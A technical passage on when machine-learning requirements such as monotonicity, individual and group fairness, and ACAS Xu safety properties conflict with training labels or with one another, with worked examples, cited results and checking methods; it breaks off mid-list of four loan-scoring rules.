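Counting changes treats a move from 1 to 2 the same as a move from 1 to 5. When the size of an error matters, the task becomes isotonic regression, which finds the monotone function with the smallest loss. For four examples in rising order with the labels 3, 4, 1, 2, the best fits are:

| Loss | Smallest possible value | A fit that reaches it |
|---|---|---|
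| Number of labels changed | 2 | 3, 4, 4, 4 |
| Total distance | 4 | 3, 3, 3, 3 |
| Total squared distance | 5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |
| Largest distance | 1.5 | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 |

The fits that change only two labels have a total distance of 5, so no fit minimises both the number of changes and the total distance. Pijls and Potharst note that Feelders (2010), in *Monotone Relabeling in Ordinal Classification*, minimises the total distance instead of the number of changes.

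Minimizing total distance splits into two-class problems, one for each threshold. In the example, the answers to "is the label at least 2?" are yes, yes, no, yes, which need one change. For 3 the answers are yes, yes, no, no, which need two changes, and for 4 they are no, yes, no, no, which need one, so the total is 4. A minimum cut solves each problem, and the solutions can be chosen so that they combine into one monotone function. *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (2019) uses the same idea for numeric targets, by finding the set of inputs on which the function should exceed each threshold.

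For squared distance and a single feature, repeatedly merging neighbouring values that are in the wrong order and replacing them with their average gives the closest monotone fit. In the example, this merges all four labels into their mean, 2.5. If the aim is instead to minimise the largest error, the lowest achievable value is half the biggest drop in any violating pair. Here the biggest drop is from 4 to 1, so a monotone function must miss one of those two labels by at least 1.5. *Fast, Provable Algorithms for Isotonic Regression in all ℓp-norms* (2015) covers losses ranging from total distance to largest distance.

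### Violations in benchmark data

Feelders and colleagues computed the smallest number of label changes for five real data sets. Dividing by the number of examples gives the forced loss:

| Data set | Examples | Comparable pairs in order | Fewest changes | Forced loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoMpg (fuel economy of cars) | 392 | 99.9% | 7 | 1.8% |
| Pima (diabetes) | 768 | 97.7% | 53 | 6.9% |
| Bond ratings | 256 | 98.9% | 28 | 10.9% |
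| Breast cancer, Ljubljana | 277 | 93.5% | 41 | 14.8% |
| Haberman (survival after surgery) | 306 | 87.7% | 55 | 18.0% |

These conflicts are far more common than those from robustness radii, which force zero or near-zero loss on the standard image sets at the usual settings. The figures may still understate the conflict, because Feelders and colleagues chose each feature's direction from its correlation with the labels in the same data.

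The share of pairs in order is a poor guide to the forced loss. Bond ratings have a larger share in order than Pima but need proportionally more changes. The share of examples involved in violations can instead overstate the loss. Cano, Luengo and García (2018), in *Label Noise Filtering Techniques to Improve Monotonic Classification*, found that across 12 data sets an average of 65 percent of examples were in at least one violating pair, although only about 2 percent of all pairs were violating. One wrong label can conflict with hundreds of correct ones, as in the conflict graph for robustness.

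A large forced loss may mean that the labels are noisy or that the requirement is false. Duivesteijn and Feelders tested this by shuffling the labels 1,000 times and counting violating pairs. The Wisconsin breast cancer data contain 9 violating pairs, compared with an average of 14,472 after shuffling, so monotonicity is very plausible there. The Haberman data contain 1,784, compared with 2,848 after shuffling. Duivesteijn and Feelders call the assumption dubious for Haberman, and relabeling such data would mean changing records to fit a false requirement.

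Finding no violations is weak evidence for a requirement when there are many features. With d independent continuous features, the probability that two random examples are comparable is 2/2^d. Among 1,000 examples with 20 such features, only about one pair would be comparable, so even random labels would usually satisfy the requirement. Real features are often correlated, which makes more pairs comparable. In the eight-feature Pima data, 7 percent of pairs are comparable.

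### Accuracy after relabeling or filtering

Duivesteijn and Feelders changed as few training labels as possible to make them monotone, then compared their monotone nearest-neighbour rule with the ordinary rule on held-out examples. The monotone rule had the lower error in 11 of 13 comparisons, though most differences were small. The error fell from 26.4 to 20.9 percent on Windsor house prices split into two classes, and from 49.8 to 42.1 percent on Boston house prices split into four. It rose slightly on the two exceptions, the Pima and Haberman data sets. *Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints to Reduce Label Noise* reports that relabeling almost always improved artificial data sets.

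Cano and colleagues, by contrast, found that relabeling reduced the average accuracy of a monotone nearest-neighbour classifier from 69 to 52 percent, while deleting suspicious examples with their best filter raised it to 71 percent. But a correct optimal relabeling leaves no pairs that violate monotonicity, and 12 percent of the examples in their relabeled data were still in such pairs, so the result is weak evidence against relabeling itself.

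Their best filter left 37 percent of the remaining examples in violating pairs. Another filter reduced this to under 5 percent, but it deleted about half the data and lowered accuracy to 51 percent. Filtering can make a classifier more accurate, but someone who needs labels that a monotone function can fit has to check the filtered data for violations.

A requirement can also reduce accuracy without contradicting any label. Koklev trained boosted decision trees on five public credit data sets, with and without monotonicity constraints, and compared their AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. On the two largest data sets, the constraints lowered AUC by 0.1 to 0.2 percent on average. The largest average loss, 2.4 percent, was on a data set of Polish company bankruptcies, where Koklev constrained 41 of the 64 features. Two companies'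 labels could contradict these constraints only if the companies had identical values for the other 23 features, so contradictions in the training labels are an unlikely cause. Koklev suggests that so many constraints restrict the model too much for a data set of about 10,500 companies.

The direction of a constraint affects AUC more than its presence does. When Koklev deliberately reversed the constraints in one of the three software libraries, the average loss in AUC rose from 0.9 to 8.6 percent, and the loss on one consumer credit data set rose from 0.2 to 21.2 percent.

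### How many labels to inspect

Computing the forced loss requires every label, and labels can be expensive when a person has to supply each one. In *Monotone Classification with Relative Approximations*, Tao (2026) asks how many of n hidden labels an algorithm must reveal to find a monotone classifier that makes few errors on all n examples. For two classes, let k* be the smallest number of errors a monotone classifier can make on these examples.

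Finding a classifier with exactly k* errors takes a number of labels proportional to n, even with a single feature and even if the algorithm knows k* in advance. Allowing slightly more errors can require far fewer labels. The number then depends on the width w, the size of the largest set of examples in which no two are comparable. The width is 1 for a single feature with no repeated values and n if no two examples are comparable.

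One of Tao's algorithms picks a random example and reveals its label. If the label is "approved", the algorithm also approves everything above that example. If it is "refused", the algorithm also refuses everything below. It then sets aside the examples that now have an answer and repeats until none are left. The expected number of errors is at most 2k*, and the expected number of labels revealed is at most of order w · log(1 + n/w). With a million examples and a width of 1, that is on the order of 20 labels.

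For the four applicants, k* is 1. If the algorithm starts with (1,1), it approves everyone and makes two errors. If it starts with (2,2) or (3,2), it makes one. Averaged over all possible orders, it makes 4/3 errors and reveals about two labels. The factor of 2 in the guarantee cannot be improved for this algorithm, because when one approved example lies below n − 1 refused ones, it makes 2 − 2/n errors in expectation, while the best classifier makes one.

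An algorithm needs at least on the order of w/ε² labels to get within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum, and Tao gives one that exceeds this bound by only logarithmic factors. It reveals a weighted sample of labels and uses it to compare classifiers with one another, because estimating each classifier's error separately would take too many labels. For example, the classifier that approves everyone may make no errors or one, depending on a single label that could be anywhere in the data.

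A test can distinguish labels that some monotone function fits from labels that need at least ξn changes by reading an expected number of labels of order w · log(1 + n/w) + 1/ξ. The savings disappear when w is close to n, as it is with many independent features.

### Opposed rules

Two monotonicity rules may point in opposite directions. If the score must not fall when a feature rises, and must not rise either, it has to stay the same, so the function must ignore that feature. This is a contradiction only if the labels depend on the feature, meaning that two examples agree on everything else but have different labels. (Strict versions of the two rules contradict each other without any labels.)

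Opposed rules on income mean that approval can depend only on credit history. The four applicants' labels allow this, because the only two applicants with the same credit history were both refused. Opposed rules on credit history mean that approval can depend only on income. The labels contradict this, because (2,2) was refused and (2,3) was approved although they have the same income. If approval must ignore income and also be monotone in credit history, the label at (1,1) has to change again.

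Rules for different ranges can conflict where the ranges overlap. Suppose one rule says a score must not fall with age from 18 to 65, and another says it must not rise from 50 to 90. The score must then be flat between 50 and 65, so two otherwise identical people aged 52 and 60 must get the same score, even if their labels differ. Ending the first range at 50 removes this conflict because the ranges then share only one age. Koklev recommends leaving age unconstrained unless the data support a direction, since its effect is often U-shaped.

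### Networks that are monotone by construction

Some networks cannot break a monotonicity rule, whatever their training data. The simplest design makes every weight nonnegative and uses activation functions that never decrease. Each layer then preserves order, so the whole network does too. When such a network is trained on labels that contradict the rule, its error is always at least as large as the forced loss. On the four applicants, it must get at least one decision wrong.

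The network's design can also cause errors. *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025) explains that a network with nonnegative weights and ReLU can compute only convex functions. The labels 0, 1, 1 at the inputs 0, 1, 2 meet the monotonicity requirement, but a convex function that fits the two outer labels can be at most 0.5 at the middle input, so the error comes from the architecture.

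Better designs remove this limitation. Sartor and colleagues prove that three hidden layers are enough to fit any monotone function at any finite set of points, if the activations alternate between leveling off on the left, as ReLU does, and on the right, as its mirror image does. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) takes the minimum over several branches, each based on the maximum of linear functions with nonnegative weights. It proves that such networks can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes on the unit cube. With enough capacity, the only training error these designs cannot avoid is the error caused by labels that violate monotonicity.

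An ordinary network can instead be trained with a penalty for breaking the rule. It may then fit contradictory labels and violate the requirement, or partly satisfy both. Sartor and colleagues point out that such penalties usually apply only at the training examples, so they guarantee nothing elsewhere. Any classifier whose training error is below the forced loss cannot be monotone, and no verifier is needed to prove it. On the Haberman data, a network that misclassifies fewer than 55 of the 306 training examples must break the rule somewhere.

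## Fairness requirements that conflict with the labels and with one another

Individual fairness requires equal treatment of similar applicants, whereas a monotonicity rule applies when one applicant ranks above another. Dwork and colleagues formalised individual fairness using outcome probabilities. For yes-or-no decisions, researchers often use a simpler version in which someone decides which pairs of people count as similar, and both members of each pair must get the same decision. The labels contradict this requirement when the two people in a pair have different labels.

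### Chains of similar people

Suppose ten loan applicants have credit scores of 610, 620 and so on up to 700, and a fairness requirement demands the same decision for any two applicants within 10 points of each other. The lender refused the five with the lowest scores and approved the other five. Only the labels at 650 and 660 violate the requirement, but changing the label at 660 to "refused" moves the violation to 660 and 670. As with global robustness, the chain of small steps forces the same decision on all ten applicants, so a model that meets the requirement gets five labels wrong even though only one pair violates it.

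The similarity requirement can be represented as a graph that joins every pair of similar people. Everyone in a connected part of the graph must get the same decision, so the repair that changes the fewest labels gives each part its majority label. A computer can find this repair quickly even for large data sets. But the requirement also covers people who are not in the data, and a future applicant can link two separate parts by being similar to someone in each.

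Dwork and colleagues' version reduces the conflict because it is a Lipschitz condition, which lets outcome probabilities change gradually. If neighbouring applicants are at distance 0.1, the probability of approval can rise from 0.05 at 610 to 0.95 at 700. The expected number of errors then falls from 5 to 2.5, the minimum this condition allows for these labels.

### Flipping labels within a limit

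Instead of removing every violation, Zhang, Tae and colleagues (2023), in *iFlipper*, set a limit m on the total. Each similar pair has a weight W_ij that grows with the similarity of its members. If y′_i is the recorded label of person i (0 or 1) and y_i is the new one, the task is to

minimise Σ |y_i − y′_i| subject to: Σ W_ij |y_i − y_j| ≤ m, and every y_i is 0 or 1.

The first sum counts the changed labels, and the second adds up the weights of the violating pairs. When m = 0, the solution assigns each connected part its majority label. Zhang and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard when the limit m is positive.

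For example, suppose each of many approved applicants is similar to d other approved applicants and to d refused ones, and relabeling the refused applicants would take too many changes. Refusing one approved applicant removes d violations with refused applicants but creates d new ones with approved applicants. Refusing two who are similar to each other reduces the total by two, because no violation arises between them. Refusing k applicants reduces the total by at most k(k − 1), and only by that much if all k are similar to one another. Deciding whether k changes can achieve this reduction therefore means deciding whether such a group exists, which is the clique problem and is NP-hard.

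Zhang and colleagues therefore let labels take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear program. Suppose the limit is 0.5 for the ten loan applicants and every similar pair has weight 1. One optimal solution leaves the refusals at 0 and lowers the five approvals to 0.5. The total change is 2.5, so any solution with whole labels needs at least three flips. Rounding 0.5 back up to 1 would restore the violation, so the algorithm first adjusts the solution to give all fractional labels the same value, then moves them all to 0 or all to 1. The total violation is a linear function of that shared value, so at least one of the two moves does not increase it. Here the algorithm moves them to 0, which takes five flips, the true minimum. In larger problems, it then undoes any flips that are not needed to meet the limit.

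On AdultCensus, a data set for predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, the violations initially totalled about 65,700. A greedy method that flipped one label at a time could not reduce them below about 4,600, while iFlipper met limits of 1,000 and 100. In another experiment on the same data, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on the repaired labels. The weighted share of similar test pairs with different predictions fell from 8.3 to 4.5 percent, and accuracy fell from 85.5 to 85.3 percent. Adding a training method designed for individual fairness reduced the share to 4.0 percent but lowered accuracy to 82.9 percent.

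Repairing the labels makes fairness violations rarer on new people but does not rule them out. The repair also treats any label that reduces fairness as biased. In AdultCensus, the labels record whether people earned more than $50,000, so most of the labels the repair flips probably become false.

Fairness requirements can also conflict with logical constraints between features. *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features* (2026) calls a classifier universally fair if every explanation of every decision is fair, and shows that such constraints can rule out all universally fair classifiers except trivial ones. For example, if a form of address always matches a person's sex, any decision explained by the form of address can equally be explained by sex.

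### Group criteria and the COMPAS dispute

Group criteria compare rates across whole groups instead of comparing individuals. The base rate p of a group is the share of its members who are positive, meaning that they have the outcome the classifier predicts, such as reoffending. Four measures are common:

- The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people predicted positive who are positive.
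- The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of negative people whom the classifier predicts positive.
- The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of positive people whom the classifier predicts negative.
- Calibration applies to scores between 0 and 1. Among the members of each group with score s, a share s must be positive.

A dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, made the conflict between these measures well known. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. ProPublica compared false positive rates while Northpointe compared predictive values, and both sets of figures were correct.

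Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, shows why the two findings go together. In a group of N people, pN are positive, and the classifier finds pN(1 − FNR) of them. For every true positive there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Dividing the number of false positives by the (1 − p)N negative people gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ (unless PPV is 1, so that there are no false positives at all). Take two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and let PPV be 0.8 and FNR 0.2 in both:

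| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Positive people | 500 | 200 |
| True positives (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
| People predicted positive | 500 | 200 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| Negative people | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

In the COMPAS data that Chouldechova analysed, 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants reoffended. Given these rates, if a risk score had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for both groups, its false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual false negative rate was lower for Black defendants, which widens the gap and brings it close to ProPublica's figure.

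### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) gives the corresponding result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, people whose true label is positive have the same average score in both groups, and people whose true label is negative do too. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

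The proof takes a few lines. Let x be the average score of negative people and y the average score of positive people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate, so

(1 − p)x + py = p.

This gives x = 1 − y for a base rate of 50 percent and x = (1 − y)/4 for a base rate of 20 percent. Both equations hold only at y = 1 and x = 0, where every positive person scores 1 and every negative person scores 0. If the base rates are equal, the two equations are the same, and one solution is to give everyone the base rate as a score.

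Allowing small deviations from the fairness requirements does not help much here. If scores are perfectly calibrated and the average scores may differ by up to 0.05 between these two groups, people with positive labels must still average at least 0.86 in both groups, and people with negative labels at most 0.09.

A network can predict its training labels perfectly whenever no two identical inputs have different labels. It then satisfies all three conditions on those data, so the labels and the criteria are compatible there. The conflict appears on new people whose outcomes the features do not fully determine, where the Bayes error is positive. Small error gaps on a memorised training set are therefore poor evidence of the gaps the network will have in use.

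Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, add the requirement that scores have the same distribution in both groups. With unequal base rates, any two of the three requirements below conflict, but what remains possible differs:

| Requirements | Scores that satisfy both |
|---|---|
| Same score distribution, and same distribution among positives and among negatives | only scores unrelated to the outcome |
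| Same distribution among positives and among negatives, and calibration | only perfect scores |
| Same score distribution and calibration | none |

Only the last pair is strictly infeasible. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate, while equal distributions make the groups' averages equal to each other. Even a constant score fails, because it cannot match two different base rates.

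Defrance and De Bie (2023), in *Maximal Fairness*, work out which of six common fairness measures for yes-or-no decisions can be equal across groups at the same time. They find 12 combinations to which no further measure can be added, seven with two measures and five with three. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ at all, a model can satisfy any finite list of fairness criteria and still violate another one, so passing such a list does not establish that a model is fair.

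### Equal selection rates

Requiring a classifier to select the same share of each group can contradict the labels. If 50 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other are labeled positive, a classifier that gets every label right selects those shares and violates the requirement. A classifier that selects a share s of a group in which a share p is labeled positive (the base rate) must be wrong about at least |p − s| of the group. For two groups, the smallest possible overall error under the requirement is therefore the difference in base rates multiplied by the smaller group's share of the population. In the example above, that is 15 percent if the groups are the same size. In Chouldechova's COMPAS data, where 40 percent of the defendants are white, it is about 5 percent.

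A classifier that already makes many errors may lose less accuracy when its selection rates for different groups are brought closer together. Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, trained a network on COMPAS data. It was right 68 percent of the time and selected the two groups at rates 28 percentage points apart. An existing method reduced the gap to 6 points and left accuracy at 67 percent. Because the network already misclassified about a third of the defendants, the method could change which errors it made without adding many. But the gap in predictive value between the groups rose from 7 to 15 points.

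Equal selection rates also conflict with equal error rates. A group's selection rate is p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR, where TPR, the true positive rate, is 1 − FNR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their selection rates differ by

(difference in base rates) · (TPR − FPR).

If two groups have base rates of 50 and 20 percent, a classifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1 in both groups selects 45 percent of the first and 24 percent of the second. Closing that gap while keeping these rates equal across groups would require TPR to equal FPR, and the classifier would then be no more likely to select a person labeled positive than one labeled negative. Matsui Smola and Smola extend this to approximate fairness, proving that the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in TPR and FPR is at least the difference in base rates times |TPR − FPR|. In this example, those two gaps must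 add up to at least 21 points.

The conflict with individual fairness arises when the groups have different qualifications. Suppose a lender approves everyone who scores at least 650, and half of one group and a fifth of the other do. To approve equal shares, the lender could keep the cut-off at 650 for the first group and lower it to 610 for the second. An applicant with a score of 630 would then be rejected in the first group but approved in the second. A lottery open to everyone would satisfy both requirements, but it would ignore the scores. If the groups have the same distribution of scores, a single cut-off satisfies both requirements.

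### When the labels are biased

All these conflicts depend on base rates, and base rates come from recorded labels. COMPAS is meant to predict reoffending, but the recorded outcome is arrest. Suppose 400 of 1,000 people reoffend in each of two groups, and the police arrest 90 percent of reoffenders in the first group and 60 percent in the second. The recorded base rates are then 36 and 24 percent. A tool that identified exactly the people who reoffend would make no errors and would treat the groups equally. Judged by the records, however, its predictive value would be 90 percent in the first group and 60 percent in the second, and its false positive rates would be 6 and 21 percent. The criteria would appear to conflict only because the labels are wrong.

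Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) generalize this point in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the qualities on which a decision should depend, such as an applicant's perseverance, from the measurements that stand in for them, such as a questionnaire score. If the measurements are accurate, an assumption they call "what you see is what you get", then it is fair to treat people with similar measurements alike. Another assumption, "we're all equal", is that groups do not differ in the underlying qualities, so any difference in their measurements reflects bias. Equal selection rates then make sense even if they contradict the recorded labels. Friedler and colleagues prove that individual fairness cannot be guaranteed without assuming that the measurements are accurate.

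The reply is hard to use in practice because nobody observes the underlying qualities, so the data alone cannot show which assumption is right. If the labels are biased, an engineer needs outside evidence of how large the bias is and whom it affects. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022) presents a method for balancing fairness criteria and acknowledges that the method can correct biased measurements only when the recorded outcomes are close to the truth.

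Equalising the recorded base rates removes the mathematical conflict whether or not the new labels are more accurate, so it cannot replace such evidence. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) cites an experiment in which Sariola and colleagues resampled hiring data until the base rates matched. The usual measures then indicated parity, but data from an audit study still showed a disparity of about 10 percent.

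### Small tolerances

The theorems leave few options when rates must be exactly equal, but engineers rarely need exact equality. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) examined how many more options a small tolerance allows. They divided each rate into one-percentage-point steps and counted the combinations of FPR, FNR and PPV that satisfy Chouldechova's identity in both groups. Across all pairs of base rates, they found 3,640 combinations when the rates had to be equal and 199,314 when they could differ by up to 10 points.

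Bell and colleagues then looked for solutions in five real data sets, including Ukrainian school examinations, Taiwanese loans and US census surveys. For each of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a sensitive attribute, a solver tried to select a fixed share of the people so that all three rates were nearly equal across groups. It succeeded for at least one share in all but three cases. They conclude that letting the rates differ by 5 percentage points usually makes a solution possible when base rates differ by up to 10 points, and sometimes when they differ by 20.

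Whether a solution exists depends on more than the size of the gap between groups' base rates. For the Ukrainian German examination, the base rates were 27 percent for rural students and 9 percent for urban ones, a gap of 18 points, and no solution existed. For long commutes in the US, the gap between racial groups was slightly larger, at 21 points, but the solver found solutions that selected anywhere from 5 to 55 percent of people. Bell and colleagues attribute the difference to the commuting data's base rates being closer to 50 percent. Dividing people by race and sex together usually widens the largest gap and leaves fewer solutions.

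*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites these results in arguing that theoretical inconsistency need not hold back responsible AI. Part of the freedom, though, comes from measuring tolerances in percentage points. Take the two groups of 1,000 people again, with base rates of 50 and 20 percent, and a cautious classifier that finds only half the positive people in each:

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 20% |
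|---|---|---|
| True positives | 250 | 100 |
| False positives | 30 | 12 |
| PPV | 89% | 89% |
| FNR | 50% | 50% |
| FPR | 6% | 1.5% |
| Positive share of people predicted negative | 35% | 11% |

All three of Bell and colleagues' rates differ by no more than 5 points between the groups, even though the base rates are 30 points apart. But someone whose true label is negative is four times as likely to be wrongly selected if they are in the first group. When few people are selected, false positive rates are low in every group, so a gap in percentage points is small even if the ratio is large. Kleinberg and colleagues measure deviations as proportions, and prove that their three conditions can hold approximately only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. US employment law also uses a ratio in the four-fifths rule, which *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints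 Help and When They Harm* describes. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the most favoured group.

The last row of the table shows another gap that the three criteria do not measure. The false omission rate, which is the share of people predicted negative who are in fact positive, differs by 23 points between the groups. If a positive prediction brings medical treatment, a patient who is passed over is much more likely to need treatment if they are in the first group.

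Jiang and Dobriban also object that Bell and colleagues' solver had everyone's true label when it selected people. Its results therefore show that a suitable selection exists, but a trained model may be unable to find it. To test what trained models can do, Jiang and Dobriban set cut-offs on a network's scores for each group, with some random decisions, to bring the groups' rates closer together. They required selection rates, TPR, FPR and PPV to be within 5 points across groups on the COMPAS data and on ACSIncome, a US income data set that they divided into five groups.

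| | COMPAS | ACSIncome |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before | 68% | 79% |
| Accuracy after | 61% | 69% |
| Best possible accuracy from the same scores | 62% | 69% |
| Gap in PPV after | 7 points | 7 points |
| Gap in false omission rate, before and after | 3 to 15 points | 8 to 23 points |

The gap in PPV was still above the target, but Jiang and Dobriban counted the target as met because the gap was within two standard deviations. The best possible accuracy comes from choosing the cut-offs with the test labels, so a better adjustment method would gain almost nothing, though a more accurate network might help. On COMPAS, predicting that nobody reoffends would be right about 54 percent of the time at Chouldechova's base rates, so the constraints removed roughly half of the network's advantage over always making that prediction.

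When Jiang and Dobriban added the false omission rate to the fairness requirements, they often found no solution at a tolerance of 5 percentage points. They then required only the true positive rate, positive predictive value and false omission rate to agree across groups to within 10 points. On ACSIncome, this lowered accuracy from 78 to 57 percent and left false positive rates 57 points apart.

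## Finding which requirements conflict

A specification may combine several kinds of requirement. For example, a lender might want scores that rise with income, similar scores for similar applicants, fixed limits for certain cases and agreement with past decisions. The half-distance condition for robustness and the base-rate theorems for fairness each cover one kind of conflict, so they can't determine whether these requirements can all be met at once. General-purpose solvers often can determine this, and they can also identify which requirements conflict.

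### Rules about single inputs

Two pointwise rules conflict if some input falls under both and no output satisfies both. Suppose that linear inequalities describe each rule's input region and its permitted outputs, and that the permitted outputs are the same throughout the region. One linear program can then test whether the regions overlap, and another whether the permitted outputs do. Neither test involves a network, so an engineer can run both before training. For ACAS Xu, the tests involve only five inputs and five scores, while a verifier must also handle the 300 ReLU units in each network.

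Some rules contain an "or": "clear of conflict must not be the top advisory" means that at least one of the other four advisories must beat it. SMT solvers, which combine logic with arithmetic, can handle such rules. If all the rules restrict only the predicted class, a single query covers every combination of them. The solver looks for an input at which every class is excluded by some applicable rule. Picking one such rule per class gives a conflicting set with at most as many rules as classes. With five advisories, checking groups of up to five rules is therefore enough, however many rules the specification contains.

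Conflicts between rules are easy to miss when the permitted outputs depend on the input. Suppose that for inputs x from 0 to 1, one rule requires the output y to be at least x and another requires it to be at most 0.5. A solver that searches for any x and y satisfying both rules could return x = 0.2 and y = 0.3, even though no y works at x = 0.8. The solver should instead search for an x at which no y satisfies both rules. In this example, those are exactly the inputs above 0.5.

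Regions can also meet only at a boundary, as in the example from Leino and colleagues where one rule covers x ≤ 0.5 and the other x ≥ 0.5. A linear program can detect this by computing the largest margin t by which an input satisfies the inequalities of both regions. In the example, x ≤ 0.5 − t and x ≥ 0.5 + t allow at most t = 0. The calculation should leave out any input that a rule fixes at an exact value. A positive margin means the rules disagree over a whole region, so at least one of them is probably wrong. A margin of zero more likely means nobody decided which rule should apply at the boundary. Making one inequality strict removes the contradiction, but a continuous network still needs a gap between the regions.

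### The ten ACAS Xu properties

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) defines ten safety properties for the 45 ACAS Xu networks. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. The system gives the advisory with the lowest score.

| Property | Situation | Requirement | Networks | Advisories allowed |
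|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder distant and much slower | score of "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 45 | 5 |
| 2 | same as property 1 | "clear of conflict" not ranked last | 36 | 5 |
| 3 | intruder straight ahead and approaching | not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 4 |
| 4 | intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower | not "clear of conflict" | 42 | 4 |
| 5 | intruder near, approaching from the left | "strong right" | 1 | 1 |
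| 6 | intruder far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | large vertical separation | no strong turn | 1 | 3 |
| 8 | large vertical separation, previous advisory "weak left" | "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | intruder nearby, previous advisory "weak right" | "strong left" | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | intruder far away | "clear of conflict" | 1 | 1 |

Each property gives a range for each input variable, so comparing the ranges shows where properties overlap. On any one network, only three pairs of properties cover the same input: 1 and 2, 1 and 6, and 1 and 7. In all three cases, a score of 0 for "clear of conflict" and 1 for every other advisory satisfies both properties. The ten properties are therefore consistent on all 45 networks.

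The properties are also weak. On 43 of the networks, a constant output satisfies every property that applies. The two exceptions are the network with properties 5 and 6 and the network with property 10. The first must advise "strong right" in one region and "clear of conflict" in another. The second must advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far away but not when it is straight ahead and close. Leino and colleagues call many expert rules underconstrained, because the rules specify what a classifier should not do, and the classifier has to learn the right answer from the training data.

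A check like this can rule out conflicting properties as the reason a repair failed. Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021), in *SpecRepair*, tried to make one network satisfy properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together. Their own tool and a competing one ran out of time after three hours, and another tool returned a network that still violated the properties. But a network that always outputs 0 for "weak left", 1 for "clear of conflict" and 2 for the rest satisfies all five, so the properties did not contradict one another.

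Properties 7 and 9 would contradict each other if an engineer widened the scope of property 9 to all 45 networks. Property 7 forbids strong turns at every input of its network, and property 9 would then require that network to advise "strong left" in one region of those inputs.

### Rules against labels

The ACAS Xu properties differ in which labels they can contradict. Properties 1 and 2 cannot contradict a label that only names the best advisory, because they allow any advisory to come first. They can contradict the lookup table's numerical scores, if the network has to match those too. Properties 3 and 4 can contradict only the label "clear of conflict". Properties 5, 6, 9 and 10 each contradict every label but one, though each applies to a single network. The lookup table is finite, so an engineer can check every entry for contradictions.

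A robustness requirement extends the check to the whole ball around each example. Property 3 covers distances from 1,500 to 1,800 feet. An encounter at 1,900 feet labeled "clear of conflict" is outside that region, but a robustness radius of 150 feet would require the same label down to 1,750 feet. If the other four inputs are within property 3's ranges, the label and the property then conflict.

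When a trained network violates a property, comparing its output with the table can show whether the labels are responsible. For one property, *Reluplex* found a violating input where the network's output differed from the table, so the network was at fault and the remedy was to retrain it.

### Correcting outputs at run time

Leino and colleagues' correction method adds a "self-correcting layer" after the network. They reverse the scoring convention, so the class with the highest score is the advice. For each input, the layer finds the rules that apply and rewrites their combined requirements as a list of alternatives. Each alternative is a set of comparisons such as "class i must outrank class j". The layer draws an arrow from i to j for each comparison, and an alternative is satisfiable exactly when its arrows form no cycle. The layer then reorders the network's scores to fit a satisfiable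 alternative, keeping the network's top class if any satisfiable alternative allows it.

Suppose the scores are 100 for "clear of conflict", 900 for "weak left", 300 for "weak right", 140 for "strong left" and 500 for "strong right". Property 2 forbids "clear of conflict" from coming last. The layer can select the alternative in which "clear of conflict" outranks "weak right" and return the scores 300, 900, 140, 100 and 500, which leaves the advice as "weak left".

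If property 3 applies and the top class is "clear of conflict", every alternative ranks another advisory above it, so the layer changes the advice even if the label is "clear of conflict". Leino and colleagues prove that if the rules allow the correct class at every input, the layer never makes a correct prediction wrong. If the rules exclude the correct class, the layer puts safety ahead of accuracy.

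If every alternative contains a cycle, the layer returns no answer. In the paper's example, this happens at x = 0.5, where each class must outrank the other. The paper points out that an unmanned aircraft cannot abort its computation in flight, so engineers need to find such inputs before deployment, which they can do by running the same cycle test on every combination of overlapping regions.

The layer can satisfy some rules that no continuous network can. If one rule covers x < 0.5 and another covers x ≥ 0.5, the layer checks which applies and reorders the scores accordingly, so its output can jump at 0.5.

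The number of combinations multiplies as rules overlap. Five overlapping rules with four alternatives each produce 1,024, and the general problem is NP-complete. On ACAS Xu, where few rules overlap, the layer added only 0.26 milliseconds.

### Four rules that cannot all hold

Relational rules can conflict even though every input has a permitted output. Let a, b and c be a model's scores for three loan applicants, and suppose the lender sets four rules:

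- Floor: a is at least 0.7.
- Monotonicity: b is at least a, because B matches A in everything except a higher income.
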